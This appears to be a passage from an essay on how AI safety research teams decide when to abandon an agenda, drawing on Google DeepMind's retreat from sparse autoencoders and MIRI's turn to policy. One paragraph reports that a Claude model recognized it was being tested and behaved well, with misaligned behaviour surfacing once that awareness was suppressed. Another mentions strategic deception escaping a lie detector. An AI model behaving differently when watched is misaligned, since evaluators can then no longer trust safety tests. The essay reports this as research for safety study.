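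In these models, a stubborn scientist helps her group only while there is still some chance of changing her mind. The benefit disappeared when scientists threw out every result they considered too unlikely. Some groups then split permanently into camps that no longer learned from one another, and when the cutoff was strict, fewer scientists ended up with the correct belief. Zollman reports that in his own model, biased communities can outperform unbiased ones, but small changes in their social structure can make them do terribly.

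It is odd to recommend even helpful bias. Wu and O'Connor argue that scientific communities have better ways to keep rival theories under study, such as central funding, which can pay some scientists to explore while letting all of them take the full evidence seriously.

### How commitment outlasts its reasons

Gabriel and O'Connor's simulated scientists never reject results that they produced themselves. Real researchers may find their own results the hardest to accept, because a team that changes course after three years on an agenda seems to be throwing those years away. Economists call those years a sunk cost, since they are gone whatever the team decides. The software and skills the team built are a better reason to stay, if they make another year on the agenda more productive than a year elsewhere.

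Researchers also come to identify with their methods. A person known for a technique has students, invitations and a reputation that depend on it, and may hear criticism of the technique as criticism of herself. Google DeepMind's interpretability team admitted to a strong bias towards exciting and complicated techniques, and said it had seen the same bias throughout its field. When the team changed direction, it said that its new work was no longer strictly mechanistic interpretability and that the label didn't matter. It wanted its members to keep their skills and concern about safety, and to apply them to whatever problems were most important. This makes it easier for researchers to give up a method, because they don't have to leave their team or profession to do so.

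### Google DeepMind's bet on sparse autoencoders

The Google DeepMind mechanistic interpretability team had made a large bet on sparse autoencoders. In April 2024, its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do further basic science on them (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). The team measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity while using only a few features at a time. The scores kept improving, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. Nanda later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

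Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then began asking what they could do with sparse autoencoders. They chose the task of recognizing harmful requests to a chatbot, even when the user disguised them with unfamiliar tricks, because they expected the autoencoders to have an edge there. They reasoned that a detector built on a few interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

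The results were the opposite. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, which weakens the objection that the team had tested a poor version of the tool.

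Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also considered negative results from parallel projects on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering models' behaviour. They argued that if the tool were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which it beats simple methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the tool even on tasks where it had looked promising, such as spotting flaws in datasets. Two of that paper's five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, were also among Smith's colleagues, so this evidence was somewhat less independent than it sounds.

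By spring 2025 the team had made research on the tool a lower priority. After interviewing Nanda that July, Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". At the end of November, the team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering. It had named its goals about 19 months earlier, about a year before it made the tool a lower priority.

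Google DeepMind's team had much stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against complete reverse-engineering, which it conceded might still work with more time and investment. The team changed course partly because something better to do had appeared. Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. This simple technique solved a real problem without anything close to complete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders didn't improve on it.

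Some readers of the announcement thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that nobody could have identified in advance how the most important breakthroughs would be useful, giving Newton's and Darwin's work as examples. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. The team said the first objection might be true and that some of the field should do undirected basic science, but it believed too many researchers were already drawn to such work. This is a claim about the value of adding more researchers, and the team admitted that it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

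*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the new approach is a half-commitment. A team that studies a model's internals but judges itself by its score on a practical task has to do the extra work of interpretability while competing with simple methods that skip it. Only work that beats those methods continues, whether or not it explains anything. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to the score. In terms of the ten-team example, a group that pursues both aims may put too little effort into each. The objection is weaker against a team that uses the task only to check whether it has understood something, as Google DeepMind's team recommends.

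### MIRI's change of course

MIRI had bet on technical alignment research, most of it theoretical. MIRI (2024) announced that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and MIRI made policy change and communication with the public its top priority. It continued to support some technical work. In December 2024, MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

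MIRI changed its strategy after a gradual shift in its views, not in response to a single experiment. It had become more pessimistic about how fast alignment research was advancing, and more hopeful about international agreements to stop AI development for a long time. The release of ChatGPT had also made many people willing to discuss extinction risk, which made a public campaign look more promising. MIRI's previous strategy update was in 2020, about three years before the new one. MIRI appointed Malo Bourgon as chief executive at about the same time as the change, so it is hard to say how much of it came from new evidence and how much from a new leader.

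A change like this is hard on employees. A reader who welcomed MIRI's decision pointed out that its staff had probably been hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, and might lack the skills for policy and outreach. The interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, by contrast, could use much of what they knew in their new work.

The decision about autoencoders is also easier for outsiders to check than MIRI's. Anyone with the right model and data can repeat the test of harmful requests and see whether the autoencoders still perform worse. MIRI's conclusion rests on an estimate of how fast a whole field is moving compared with how fast AI is improving, and people who read the same papers disagree about it. The estimate also applies to every technical agenda, while the evidence on autoencoders mostly concerns one method. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate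 therefore has little reason to look for a better agenda and a strong reason to leave technical research.

### Laboratories that run several agendas

A large company can commit to several agendas at once by giving each its own team. Suppose a company in the ten-team example has 50 researchers. If it forms five teams of ten, one for each agenda, its chance of solving the problem is 0.20. If each of the five teams covers all five agendas, its chance is about 0.10, even though each agenda gets ten researchers' worth of effort either way. A nonprofit with ten researchers can't do this and would do better to choose one agenda and leave the rest to others.

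A company can also drop an agenda without closing, and the fate of OpenAI's Superalignment plan suggests it can do so quietly. Anthropic declined to bet on a single scenario about how hard alignment is, so it would still have its training methods if interpretability failed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the field needs a portfolio of different methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. His team could narrow its work partly because others were covering the rest.

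The agendas inside one company may also share an assumption about what future AI will look like, in which case a company with five empirical agendas is still making one bet about it. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that its own work, and nearly all empirical safety research, would be less useful if the first very powerful AI is wildly different from today's language models. The team thinks this is unlikely if very powerful AI arrives soon.

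### Committing with a way out

A team can work hard on an agenda it thinks will probably fail, as long as it decides beforehand when to reconsider. Google DeepMind's team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers without a result can extend the period once, for a fixed time. The team stops every few days to ask what it has found, and at the end of the period it ideally talks to someone outside the project.

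A short time limit can work well if good directions show early signs of promise. Suppose one direction in five is good, a good one has a 30% chance of showing promise in any two-week period, and a bad one never does. If a team allows each direction at most two periods, it drops 49% of the good ones but finds about 1.4 good directions a year. If it allows ten periods, it drops only 3% of them but finds about 0.6 a year, because it spends so long on the bad ones. With the two-period limit, the team would find no good directions if they showed no promise for the first ten weeks. The team accepts that some research, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer periods.

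It also separates the problem from the method, so a researcher can stay with a hard problem for years while trying a new approach every two weeks. This partly answers the complaint that short limits drive people towards easy problems, though not for problems where every approach needs months of groundwork.

A whole agenda needs a later review date, by which a good agenda would probably look different from a bad one. Suppose a team gives its agenda a 50% chance of being workable. If a workable agenda would pass a test by the review date 80% of the time, and an unworkable one 20% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 20%. If the review comes so early that a workable agenda would pass only 25% of the time, and an unworkable one still 20%, a failure lowers the chance only to 48%, so a team that stopped then would be acting on almost no evidence.

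The team should also write down in advance what result would make it stop. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. They chose a task that should have suited the tool, so its failure was more informative than failure on a random task. This condition can still mislead, because a method may have no use until models or tools improve, and a team may start aiming at the test instead of the goal. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

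The person who set the condition for continuing an agenda may be the least able to apply it. A leader whose reputation depends on the agenda can nearly always find a reason why the test was unfair, and sometimes she will be right. It helps if someone with no stake in the agenda decides whether the team has met the condition, and if the researchers know they will still have jobs if the answer is no. A funder who pays in stages can arrange both by appointing the reviewer and promising a few months' salary to people who stop.

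Researchers who drop an approach can also help others by saying what would bring them back. Smith and colleagues said they might return to the tool if they found an important and tractable line of work on it, or if others made significant progress on its core problems. They also listed what it was still good for, such as finding unexpected flaws in data. Researchers who want to continue can see which problems to work on, and newcomers can see why a large team left. One long-standing critic of interpretability thanked Google DeepMind's team for writing up its reasons, because most people change course quietly.

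Teams on the same agenda should set different conditions for stopping. If they all plan to stop after the same disappointing result, one unlucky experiment can end all work on the agenda at once. If some will stop after one failure and others only after three, teams leave gradually as evidence against the agenda accumulates. The last team keeps working after the others have left, as Priestley did with phlogiston, but it has agreed to stop by a set date.
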